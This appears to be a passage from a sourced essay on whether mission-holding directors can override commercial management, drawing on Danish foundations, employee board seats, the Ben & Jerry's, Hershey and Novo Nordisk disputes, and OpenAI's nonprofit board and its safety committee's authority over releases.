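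Hansmann and Thomsen think this sense of duty may matter more than independence alone. They believe directors come to see themselves as the founder's heirs and run the company as if they owned it. They say they can't distinguish this, with their data, from the simpler explanation that separate boards are harder for management to influence. The difference matters for a safety mission because directors who are merely independent could pursue any purpose the charter gave them, whereas "virtual owners" have learned to judge the company largely by its profits.

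### Whether profit creates the distance

A company may get a high score because it is successful. Good profits make it easier to list shares on the stock exchange, buy a second company or pay for a separate office. Each of these adds a point, even if the foundation's directors contribute nothing.

Hansmann and Thomsen tested whether profits created distance by reconstructing the index for 1998, five years before their main data begin. The 1998 scores predicted profitability in 2003–2008 about as well as the later scores did. Profitability in 1998 did not predict later profitability. Companies that were more profitable in 1998 had slightly lower scores afterwards, whereas their scores should have been higher if profits created distance.

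These tests make simple reverse causation less likely, but one year of profits is a noisy measure, and Hansmann and Thomsen concede that a five-year average might have given a different answer. The scores also barely change over time, so the 1998 score is nearly the same measurement as the later one. A lasting cause of both good governance and good profits, such as a capable founder who planned the succession well, would produce the same pattern.

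Comparing each company only with itself over time removes such lasting differences. When Hansmann and Thomsen did this, the estimated effect of an extra point fell from 1.1 percentage points to 0.06. But so few companies changed their score during the period that the margin of error runs from roughly −1.9 to +2.0, so the result is almost no evidence for or against an effect. The main argument for a causal reading is historical. Foundation directors told Hansmann and Thomsen that nobody had thought much about these arrangements, which often reflected the founder's family and friends rather than a plan for the business. If so, the scores are partly accidental, and less likely to reflect other differences between the companies. Still, Hansmann and Thomsen think the largest differences in average returns are too big to be effects of governance alone.

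### Employee seats in Germany

Danish employees can elect a third of the directors of both the company and the foundation, although they did so at only about a fifth of the foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen found no significant relationship between profitability and the employees' share of seats. But employees choose whether to claim their seats, so companies with employee directors may differ from the rest in other ways. A law that requires some companies to have employee directors and exempts similar ones allows a better comparison.

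A change in German law accidentally created two groups of companies that researchers can compare. For decades, the law had required many stock corporations to give employee representatives a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform abolished this requirement for corporations formed after August 1994 but kept it for existing ones. According to Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Boardroom*, companies with and without the obligation have operated side by side ever since.

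*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares stock corporations formed just before the reform with those formed just after it. Companies formed at different times might also differ because of their age or the state of the economy when they started, so the paper makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change at that date. If a gap between older and younger firms appeared only among stock corporations, the employee seats would be the likely cause.

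The seats had no detectable effect on wages or on wage differences between workers. This was true even at companies with particularly flexible wages, so rigid pay agreements can't be the whole explanation. Workers also didn't receive a larger share of profits when their company did well.

German companies with employee directors had 40% to 50% more long-term capital, such as buildings and equipment, according to a summary of the study by Jäger and colleagues. This result is more surprising because an old argument, known as the hold-up problem, predicts that owners will invest less when workers have power, since workers can demand a share of the returns once the company has bought the machines. Jäger and colleagues also use the result to rule out the possibility that the seats raised workers' bargaining power while lower investment held wages down. They made the increase the main finding of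 an early version of the paper, but in a later abstract they write only that employee seats "if anything" raise investment. I would put more weight on the absence of a large fall in investment than on the exact size of the rise.

### Employee seats in Finland

Finland introduced a weaker right in 1991. In companies with at least 150 employees, workers can elect 20% of the members of either the board or the management group, whichever the employer chooses, unless the two sides agree on a different arrangement. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, workers in about 15% of the companies use the default right to board seats, while those in 40% negotiate alternatives such as advisory panels or regular meetings with top management.

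*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) uses the size threshold to estimate the law's effects, comparing changes after 1991 in companies the law covered with changes in companies it didn't. Labour productivity rose in the covered companies. Their workers were no less likely to quit, which counts against the theory that people stay in a job when they have a say in it. The covered companies dismissed fewer workers, at least during the recession that followed the law. An earlier draft of the paper reports at most small improvements in other measures of job quality, and a still earlier one reports slight increases in company survival and capital per worker.

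These are effects of the law as a whole, and only 15% of the companies it covered used the default right to board seats. If only those companies changed their behaviour, the average effect across all covered companies would be 15% of the effect at those companies. Board seats could therefore have had a larger effect than the small average, or the gains could have come from the panels and meetings.

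### Votes, information and shared interests

Employee directors with a third of the seats cannot win a vote alone. On a board of nine, they need two allies, and with a fifth of the seats they would need more. Lack of votes is an obvious explanation for the unchanged wages in Germany. It would also explain the contrast with Danish foundations, which control a majority of the votes and whose companies replace managers more readily after a loss. But neither the German nor the Finnish comparison includes companies where employees had a majority, so neither can show that more votes would have raised pay.

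German employee directors probably did want something different, as those in the Swedish survey did when employees' interests were at stake. If so, people with a clear interest in higher wages sat on these boards for years without a measurable effect on wages. This is a discouraging precedent for a trust that appoints a minority of directors, because choosing people who care about the mission meets only one of the four conditions for changing a decision.

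Harju and colleagues attribute the Finnish results mainly to better sharing of information. The law's chief aim was to improve communication between workers and management, and productivity rose, as one would expect if it succeeded. Even if they can't outvote anyone, worker representatives can tell executives things they don't know about the business, and workers may accept bad news more readily from a colleague who has seen the accounts.

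The results are also compatible with shareholders and employees having shared interests. Shareholders can gain from higher productivity and well-chosen investment, and a company that expects to recover from a recession may save money by keeping experienced staff. But at a given level of output, higher wages reduce profits. Employees' board seats seem to have had more effect where both sides could gain than on wages.

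A safety-minded director could benefit from the same pattern when, for example, a cheap extra test would also spare the company an embarrassing failure. A long delay to a profitable product is more like a wage rise, since the owners bear the cost. An outside appointee also starts without the employee director's main asset, daily knowledge of the work. Giving staff a way to reach that director could help, and the Finnish experience suggests that regular meetings might partly achieve this without another board seat.

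## Three companies where mission-holding directors met commercial management

Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk each had an open fight between directors with a mission and the people running the business, unlike most of the companies in the Danish and German studies. Court filings and press reports show what each side wanted and who gave way. Charities held most of the votes at Hershey and Novo Nordisk, while the directors responsible for the mission at Ben & Jerry's sat on the board of a company that somebody else owned.

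These cases are well documented because the conflicts became public. When a director privately persuades a CEO to drop a plan, no lawsuit records it. The cases can therefore show how such directors win or lose open disputes, but not how often private persuasion works.

### Ben & Jerry's

In 2000, the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its political campaigns. The merger agreement kept a separate board for the new subsidiary. Most of its members were independent directors, called Class I directors, who chose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever was responsible for finance and operations, and could appoint and remove the CEO after consulting the independent directors, who had no veto.

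Unilever owned the business and received its profits. No charity appointed the independent directors, but the agreement made them responsible for a purpose other than profit, so they were mission-holding directors in most respects.

Some decisions, such as where to sell a product, concern both the mission and operations. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, refused to comply, and several American states withdrew investments from Unilever in protest. In June 2022, before the change took effect, Unilever sold Zinger the brand's Israeli rights, which let him keep selling in the West Bank.

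Ben & Jerry's sued its parent, Unilever, to block the deal with Zinger. According to Fortune (2022), it argued that its founders had insisted that the merger agreement explicitly give an independent board authority to protect the brand. The judge declined to stop the deal while the case continued, and the two sides settled that December, with Zinger keeping the rights. The independent directors had supported a public commitment to leave the West Bank, but sales there never stopped, because Unilever could dispose of the business there without the directors' votes.

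Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever a second time in November 2024, accusing it of censoring the company's statements about Gaza and other subjects. Ben & Jerry's CEO, David Stever, left in March 2025. Ben & Jerry's claims that Unilever ousted him for supporting the independent board, while Unilever described his departure as part of a wider restructuring, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). Unilever has also denied any censorship and said that Stever resigned voluntarily, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports. No court has decided which account is right. But the independent directors could not have kept Stever if Unilever wanted him out, and any successor would know that.

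The dispute then moved to the directors. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) gives a timeline that relies heavily on the plaintiffs' allegations. In April 2025, Unilever began an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the brand funds. An investigation of the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, followed in the autumn. The plaintiffs say Unilever used both to weaken independent oversight. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports that Mittal has since filed a separate defamation suit, alleging that Unilever threatened to announce it was removing her for financial misconduct unless she left voluntarily. Unilever and its former ice cream division are asking the court to dismiss her suit.

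In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream division as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the shares. The Ben & Jerry's board came under new rules at about the same time, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. Mittal, who had joined in 2008, had to leave, as did two other directors. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). Magnum defended the new rules as better governance.

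The Ben & Jerry's Foundation also joined the lawsuit. It had asked to join in December 2025, after the parent stopped providing funding that the foundation considered already approved, according to McQuiston (2026), *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of another. He held that neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules for directors, and the directors may sue in their own names over missed payments. Mishra (2026) reports in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit* that Magnum welcomed the ruling, which also made it the main defendant in place of Unilever.

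The independent directors were supposed to protect the company's mission against its owner, but the court found that the 2000 agreement gave them no right to bring the company's claims. If the owner's nominees now make up the board, they are unlikely to bring those claims either. This makes the challenge to the eligibility rules important, since a right to choose successors means little if the owner can decide who is eligible and apply its rules to people already in office.

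So far the parent has won the disputes over the West Bank, the CEO and the board. Co-founder Ben Cohen wants to buy the brand back, but Magnum has repeatedly refused to sell, according to RetailDetail's *Un juge rejette la plupart des plaintes déposées par Ben & Jerry’s*.

### Hershey's attempted sale

The Milton Hershey School Trust had far more legal power over its company. Milton Hershey and his wife founded a boarding school for orphans in 1909, and in 1918 he gave its trust nearly everything he owned, including his shares in the chocolate maker. In 2002, the trust held 32% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes, so its trustees could replace the company's directors or sell control. The trust's legal purpose was to support the school, and its deed did not require the trustees to keep the company.

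*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) recounts the events of 2002 almost day by day. About 57% of the trust's assets were in Hershey stock, so a bad decade for the chocolate business could have seriously hurt the school. The trustees decided to look for a buyer. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises charities in the state, had reportedly urged them the previous December to diversify.

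The Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on July 25. Hershey's CEO, Richard Lenny, told employees that he disagreed with it and had offered the trust other ways to diversify. Residents of the town of Hershey rallied because they feared that a buyer would close the old factory. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale and went to court.

Fisher's main witness, former Hershey CEO Richard Zimmerman, predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants. Fisher's lawyers conceded that diversifying was desirable but saw no need to do it immediately. They also argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity fulfils its purpose, which in this case was educating needy children.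 Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* calls the attorney general's argument novel and says it reversed the basic principles of trust law.

The judge sided with Fisher and issued a preliminary injunction on September 4. He cited the likely job losses and noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs. Legal experts quoted in the press expected an appeals court to overturn the injunction.

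The trustees met on September 17, before the appeals court ruled on the injunction, to consider two serious bids. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. By then the chairman of the trustees had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. After ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The next day, the court upheld the injunction by four votes to one.

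All seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale later left, along with three who had opposed it. In November, Pennsylvania passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the effect on the community and notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary.

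The trustees held the votes, had the information they needed and had found willing buyers. They failed because an official outside the company had power over the trust, and because enough trustees changed their position under pressure. State attorneys general supervise charities, which is also why they later had a say in OpenAI's restructuring.

### What the sale was worth to shareholders

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the failed sale cost. Their method, an event study, compares a stock's return on the day of some news with the return one would expect from the stock market's movement that day. They estimated the expected return as

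*E(R) = λ + φM*,

where *M* is the return of the S&P 500 index on the same day. They chose the constants *λ* and *φ* to fit Hershey's returns over the 100 trading days before the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Press reveals the plan to sell | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
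| September 4 | Judge blocks the sale for the time being | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | First trading day after the trustees give up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row does not quite add up because of rounding.)

Hershey's abnormal returns usually had a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The July jump was roughly 21 times that, which chance can't plausibly explain. Other listed chocolate and food companies had no comparable jump in July or fall in September. The results also barely changed when Klick and Sitkoff accounted for a strike at Hershey's factories that spring.

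They estimate from these movements that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust lost about $850 million of that, some 15% of its value, or $67,000 for each resident of the town. The total depends on which prices one compares. At the roughly 140 million shares implied by Wrigley's offer, the July jump added $2.2 billion and the final fall removed $1.2 billion. The final fall probably understates the loss, because investors had already started to doubt that the sale would happen.

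The statistics are convincing evidence that the news raised the share price, but less convincing about why. Klick and Sitkoff interpret the jump as a sign of agency costs, the losses that arise when people manage money for others and have little reason to do it well. They argue that if the trustees had used their votes effectively, the company would already have been worth more and the news should have moved the price less. Hershey's history gives this argument some support, since its managers had been cautious for decades because they feared endangering the school's dividends, and had fallen behind rivals abroad.

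But the share price of a well-run company also rises when a takeover becomes likely. A buyer may pay extra because it can combine two sales forces, or because it overestimates what the company is worth. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, and argue that the trustees gave up money in any case. They are right about that, but it doesn't show that the trust had governed the company badly, and a study of one company provides little evidence about charities in general.

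The study also treats the shareholders' loss as a loss to society, which is harder to accept. Some of the expected gain would have come from closing plants, and the share price doesn't include the harm to workers and the town. The $850 million is a better, though imperfect, measure of harm to the trust's own mission. The school had about 1,700 pupils some years later and already had more income than it spent, so it isn't clear how much another $850 million would have helped needy children unless the trustees had also been willing to expand the school.

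### Hershey after 2002

The trust's votes were still effective for other purposes. In 2007, Hershey announced that it would close some American plants, lay off workers and build a factory in Mexico. Soon afterwards the CEO resigned, and the trust replaced several of the company's directors. The trustees had as large a share of the votes as in 2002, but this time they wanted to change the company's leadership rather than its owner, and nobody with power over the trust stopped them. (The plan also meant that the workers had kept their independent employer but not all of their jobs.)

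In June 2016, Hershey's board rejected a takeover proposal worth about $23 billion from Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits. Mondelez gave up two months later. The trust still held most of the votes, so no buyer could take control without its agreement, and blocking a sale was much easier for it than arranging one had been. The decision was formally the directors', and it isn't clear from public accounts how far they were following the trustees' wishes. The trustees may have liked the company's independence, or they may have expected another fight with the attorney general under the stricter law.

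### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk through a holding company that has roughly three-quarters of the votes and a little over a quarter of the capital. The foundation can therefore choose every shareholder-elected director, and those directors form a majority of the board. Its charter requires it to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. As at many Danish foundations, the company's commercial success is part of the mission.

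In 2025, Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, was losing ground in the United States to Eli Lilly and to cheaper copies of its drugs. In May, the company announced that CEO Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would step down by mutual agreement with the board, citing market challenges and the falling share price. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and the company's CEO from 2000 to 2016, began attending board meetings as an observer. Mike Doustdar, a longtime Novo Nordisk executive, took over as CEO in August.

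The board then proposed to add some new skills while keeping most of its members, but the foundation wanted a wider and faster change. In October, chair Helge Lund and six other directors announced they would leave because they could not agree with the foundation. Sørensen thought the old board had reacted too slowly to problems in the American market, according to insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας*. At a special meeting in November, shareholders elected him chair of the company as well.

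Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.6% of Novo Nordisk at the end of 2025, abstained in that vote. It abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, 2026, in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). Its guidelines call for independent boards that avoid conflicts of interest. The abstentions could not change the result, because the foundation had a majority on its own. Sørensen is expected to hold both chairs for two to three years while the company reorganises.

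For the 2026 annual meeting, the company nominated Jan van de Winkel, who co-founded and runs the Danish biotechnology company Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, who had held senior posts at Takeda and Eli Lilly. Both had long experience in the drug industry, in line with Sørensen's promise to bring in more pharmaceutical and commercial expertise. The shares had fallen 49% over the year to early February, but this is weak evidence about the new board, which had been in office for less than three months.

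Two of the old leaders have since found posts with another Danish industrial foundation or its company. *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post* (Jæger, 2026) reports that Jørgensen will become chair of the drug maker Lundbeck, formally in 2027. *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (B.T., 2026) reports that Karsten Munk Knudsen, Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, will run the Lundbeck Foundation, which owns a large part of Lundbeck, from January 2027. Executives who lose one foundation's confidence can evidently still work for another, which may make it easier for Danish executives to leave without resisting.

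Sørensen's two jobs reduce the distance between foundation and company. Hansmann and Thomsen linked greater distance to higher profits, although their index would treat a shared chair like any other shared director. He chairs both the company's board and the foundation board that must judge how well it and the company perform. He will know far more about the company than a distant foundation chair could, but may be slower to see his own mistakes.

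He is also a former CEO chairing the board while a new CEO runs the company, which Quigley and Hambrick associate with slower change. But he came back after nine years because he wanted the company to change faster, so their average result may be a poor guide to this case.

### The four conditions compared

| Condition | Ben & Jerry's, 2021–2026 | Hershey, 2002 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
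| Wanted something different from those in charge | Yes: an end to West Bank sales and freedom to take political positions | Yes: to sell a company whose CEO opposed the sale | Yes: a broader change of directors than the board proposed |
| Knew in time | Doubtful for the sale to Zinger, since they sued only after Unilever announced it | Yes, they began the process themselves | Yes, through Sørensen's role as an observer |
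| Had the votes | A majority on the subsidiary's board, but none at the parent | 77% of the company's votes | About three-quarters of the company's votes |
| Could make the decision stick | No | No | Yes, so far |

At first sight, the table suggests that voting control works but appointment rights alone do not. The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's could choose their successors and held six of eight seats, but they lost on almost every point. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had voting control and replaced the leadership within months.

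Ben & Jerry's shows that a majority of board seats may not be enough if the important powers lie elsewhere. Its independent directors could outvote the nominees of its parent company, Unilever, at every meeting, but Unilever chose the CEO, controlled the money and could sell parts of the business. A trust that elects most of an independent company's directors is in a stronger position because that board hires the CEO, though it still needs rules that nobody else can rewrite.

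Hershey is the exception, because its trustees could not carry out their decision even though they had nearly the same share of the votes as Novo Nordisk's foundation has. Voting control protected them from the company's managers and other shareholders, but not from the state. The Danish regulator has no such power over business decisions, so Sørensen did not face a comparable risk.

The three groups also wanted very different things. Novo Nordisk's foundation wanted the company to compete better, as did most other shareholders, even if some disliked its methods. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to take political positions that could drive away the owner's customers and investors. This difference might explain the results just as well as the voting rights do. The Hershey case is evidence against an explanation based on money alone, because the sale failed even though it would have made every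 shareholder richer.

In all three disputes, many on the losing side also lost their seats. Six directors left the Ben & Jerry's board, all seven trustees who had wanted to continue the Hershey sale left, and seven directors left Novo Nordisk's board. A director who loses an open dispute can thus lose all influence over later decisions. Directors who understand this may give way early to keep their seats. So public disputes probably arise mainly when one side has misjudged its strength or cares too much about the issue to compromise.

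The most useful test for a safety mission would be a case in which a charity with most of the votes orders a profitable company to give up revenue for the public's benefit. None of these three companies provides one. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted such a sacrifice but lacked the power to impose it. The charities at Hershey and Novo Nordisk had the votes, but in their main disputes Hershey's used them to seek more money for its school and Novo Nordisk's to seek a stronger business.

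## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a closer test of whether a charity that legally controls a valuable business will make it earn less when that benefits the public. A nonprofit has controlled the business from the start. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

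The nonprofit's directors dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back. OpenAI later gave a committee of directors authority over safety, and in 2025 two state attorneys general included that authority in the terms of a new corporate structure. In 2026 the company paused training twice, restricted one model and withheld another. The reasons for the 2023 dismissal are now fairly clear, but little is public about what the directors did in 2026.

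### The directors who dismissed Altman

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns and kept control of the subsidiary. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no say in choosing its directors. The directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors.

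Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six on the board. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. They held no OpenAI stock and were responsible for a charitable purpose, so they were mission-holding directors.

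The three outside directors held only half of the board's six votes, so they needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. Sutskever, a co-founder who worked with Altman every day, also supplied much of the written case against him. The dismissal therefore doesn't show what outside directors can do by themselves.

### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." The directors gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim CEO. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

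By Monday, Murati was supporting Altman's return, and the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a job for everyone. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

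Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees could also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or bewilderment at the board's brief explanation, so nobody can say how many signed for the money. Whatever their reasons, Microsoft's offer made leaving much less risky.

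Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

The old directors had the votes and the legal power, and no court or shareholder overruled them. But enforcing their decision would have left them in charge of a company with few staff, as in the earlier model of an empty threat. They had also done little to prepare for that possibility. Their chosen successor changed sides within days, their main supplier of computing power was offering jobs to their employees, and they had publicly explained their decision in only one phrase.

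In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to cheer Altman's dismissal, but had not expected them to feel strongly about it either. He also recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Evidently, not all the directors held that view firmly enough to withstand the threat.

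### Trust in the CEO and concerns about safety

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale interviewed former directors and executives and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

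Sutskever's deposition mostly supports this. He testified that, at the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Much of the material came from Murati, and Sutskever conceded that he did not check some of it with the people involved. The memo's complaints are about how Altman managed people, and a commercial board could have dismissed a CEO for the same reasons.

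In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported an example from 2022, when Altman told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three new features for GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

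These accounts can be reconciled. WilmerHale looked for a safety concern that had triggered the dismissal and did not find one, while Toner explained why she could no longer oversee safety. A director who relies on the CEO's reports can't judge whether a model is ready if those reports may be false. Still, the directors did not ask OpenAI to delay or withdraw anything in November 2023. I would count the episode as a dismissal over trust, which mattered partly because of safety, rather than a case of directors choosing safety over revenue.

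OpenAI has published only a summary of WilmerHale's report, and the directors who commissioned the review had replaced the people it criticised. Toner was defending her own decision. But in both accounts, the directors who dismissed Altman relied on information they could not independently verify, and the dismissal was reversed.

The dismissal, which OpenAI's structure had made possible, started the company's effort to change that structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

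### A committee with authority over releases

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, its first members included Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, had just resigned, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products."

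Four months later Altman left the committee, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US military's Cyber Command, was the fourth member. The committee would now supervise safety evaluations and could delay a launch until OpenAI dealt with the committee's concerns.

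OpenAI's wording left some doubt about who held this power. According to the statement that the journalist Peters quoted, the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board." This could mean that the committee's four directors can stop a model alone, or that they need the support of the rest of the board. The difference would matter most if Altman, who sits on the full board but not the committee, wanted to release a model and the committee did not.

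Kolter described the committee's power modestly in an interview with O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, saying it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He would have given the same answer either way, so the lack of any announced veto is almost no evidence of whether the committee has used its power.

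### The 2025 agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI wanted a structure that would let it raise more money. Because its assets belonged to a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the change, as Pennsylvania's attorney general had objected to the sale of Hershey. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for about a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

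In late October 2025, both officials agreed not to oppose a revised plan. The for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, as CalMatters reported in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation also kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, which it holds through a special class of shares.

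| | November 2023 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could dismiss the CEO | The nonprofit's directors | The company's directors, whom the Foundation appoints and can remove |
| The nonprofit's share of the money | Whatever remained after investors received their capped returns | About 26% of the company |
| Who could stop a release over safety | The full board | The SSC as well |
| What directors may consider in safety decisions | The nonprofit's mission | The mission only, even on the company's board |
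| Part played by the attorneys general | General supervision of charities | Specific conditions, regular meetings and advance notice of major changes |

OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, which departs from a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, counts this as the most important of 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained, because it bars directors from weighing stockholders' financial interests in those decisions. The rule applies only if directors treat the question as one of safety. If there is disagreement over whether a launch date is a safety decision or a commercial one, the answer could determine which duty applies.

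The agreements confirm the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the Foundation's board with authority across the whole business. It can require safeguards or halt a deployment, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The Foundation must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts any restriction on its governance rights. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. This protects the directors from what happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the owner changed the rules on who could serve on the board.

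Some critics doubted that any of it would change much. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This is a little overstated, since the directors did dismiss the CEO in 2023. But they failed to keep him out, so the episode hardly refutes Weissman. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode was more hopeful. He told O'Brien that some of the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, and he thought it mattered whether the SSC could hire its own staff.

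The Foundation's stake may also make its directors more reluctant to accept a costly delay. If a delay reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion that it could otherwise spend on its charitable work. None of that money belongs to the directors, and the agreements require them to ignore stockholders' interests in safety decisions. But a director who thought the Foundation's grants would do great good might count the lost grants as a loss to the mission, and so find the delay harder to justify.

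### One set of directors on two boards

When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and Taylor chaired both boards. The Foundation's right to replace the company's directors adds little protection if its own directors would have to remove themselves. The two boards shared far more members than their counterparts did at the Danish companies that performed best in Hansmann and Thomsen's study.

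Kolter was the exception, because he sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can still attend all of the company's board meetings and see its information on safety decisions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who are not on the company's board, including the SSC's chair.

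The OpenAI Foundation found another in September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, when it announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

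According to a footnote in the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, as a senior technical adviser, from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This probably applies only to his government work, because "senior technical adviser" is his government post and he could hardly serve on the SSC if the recusal also covered his work for OpenAI.

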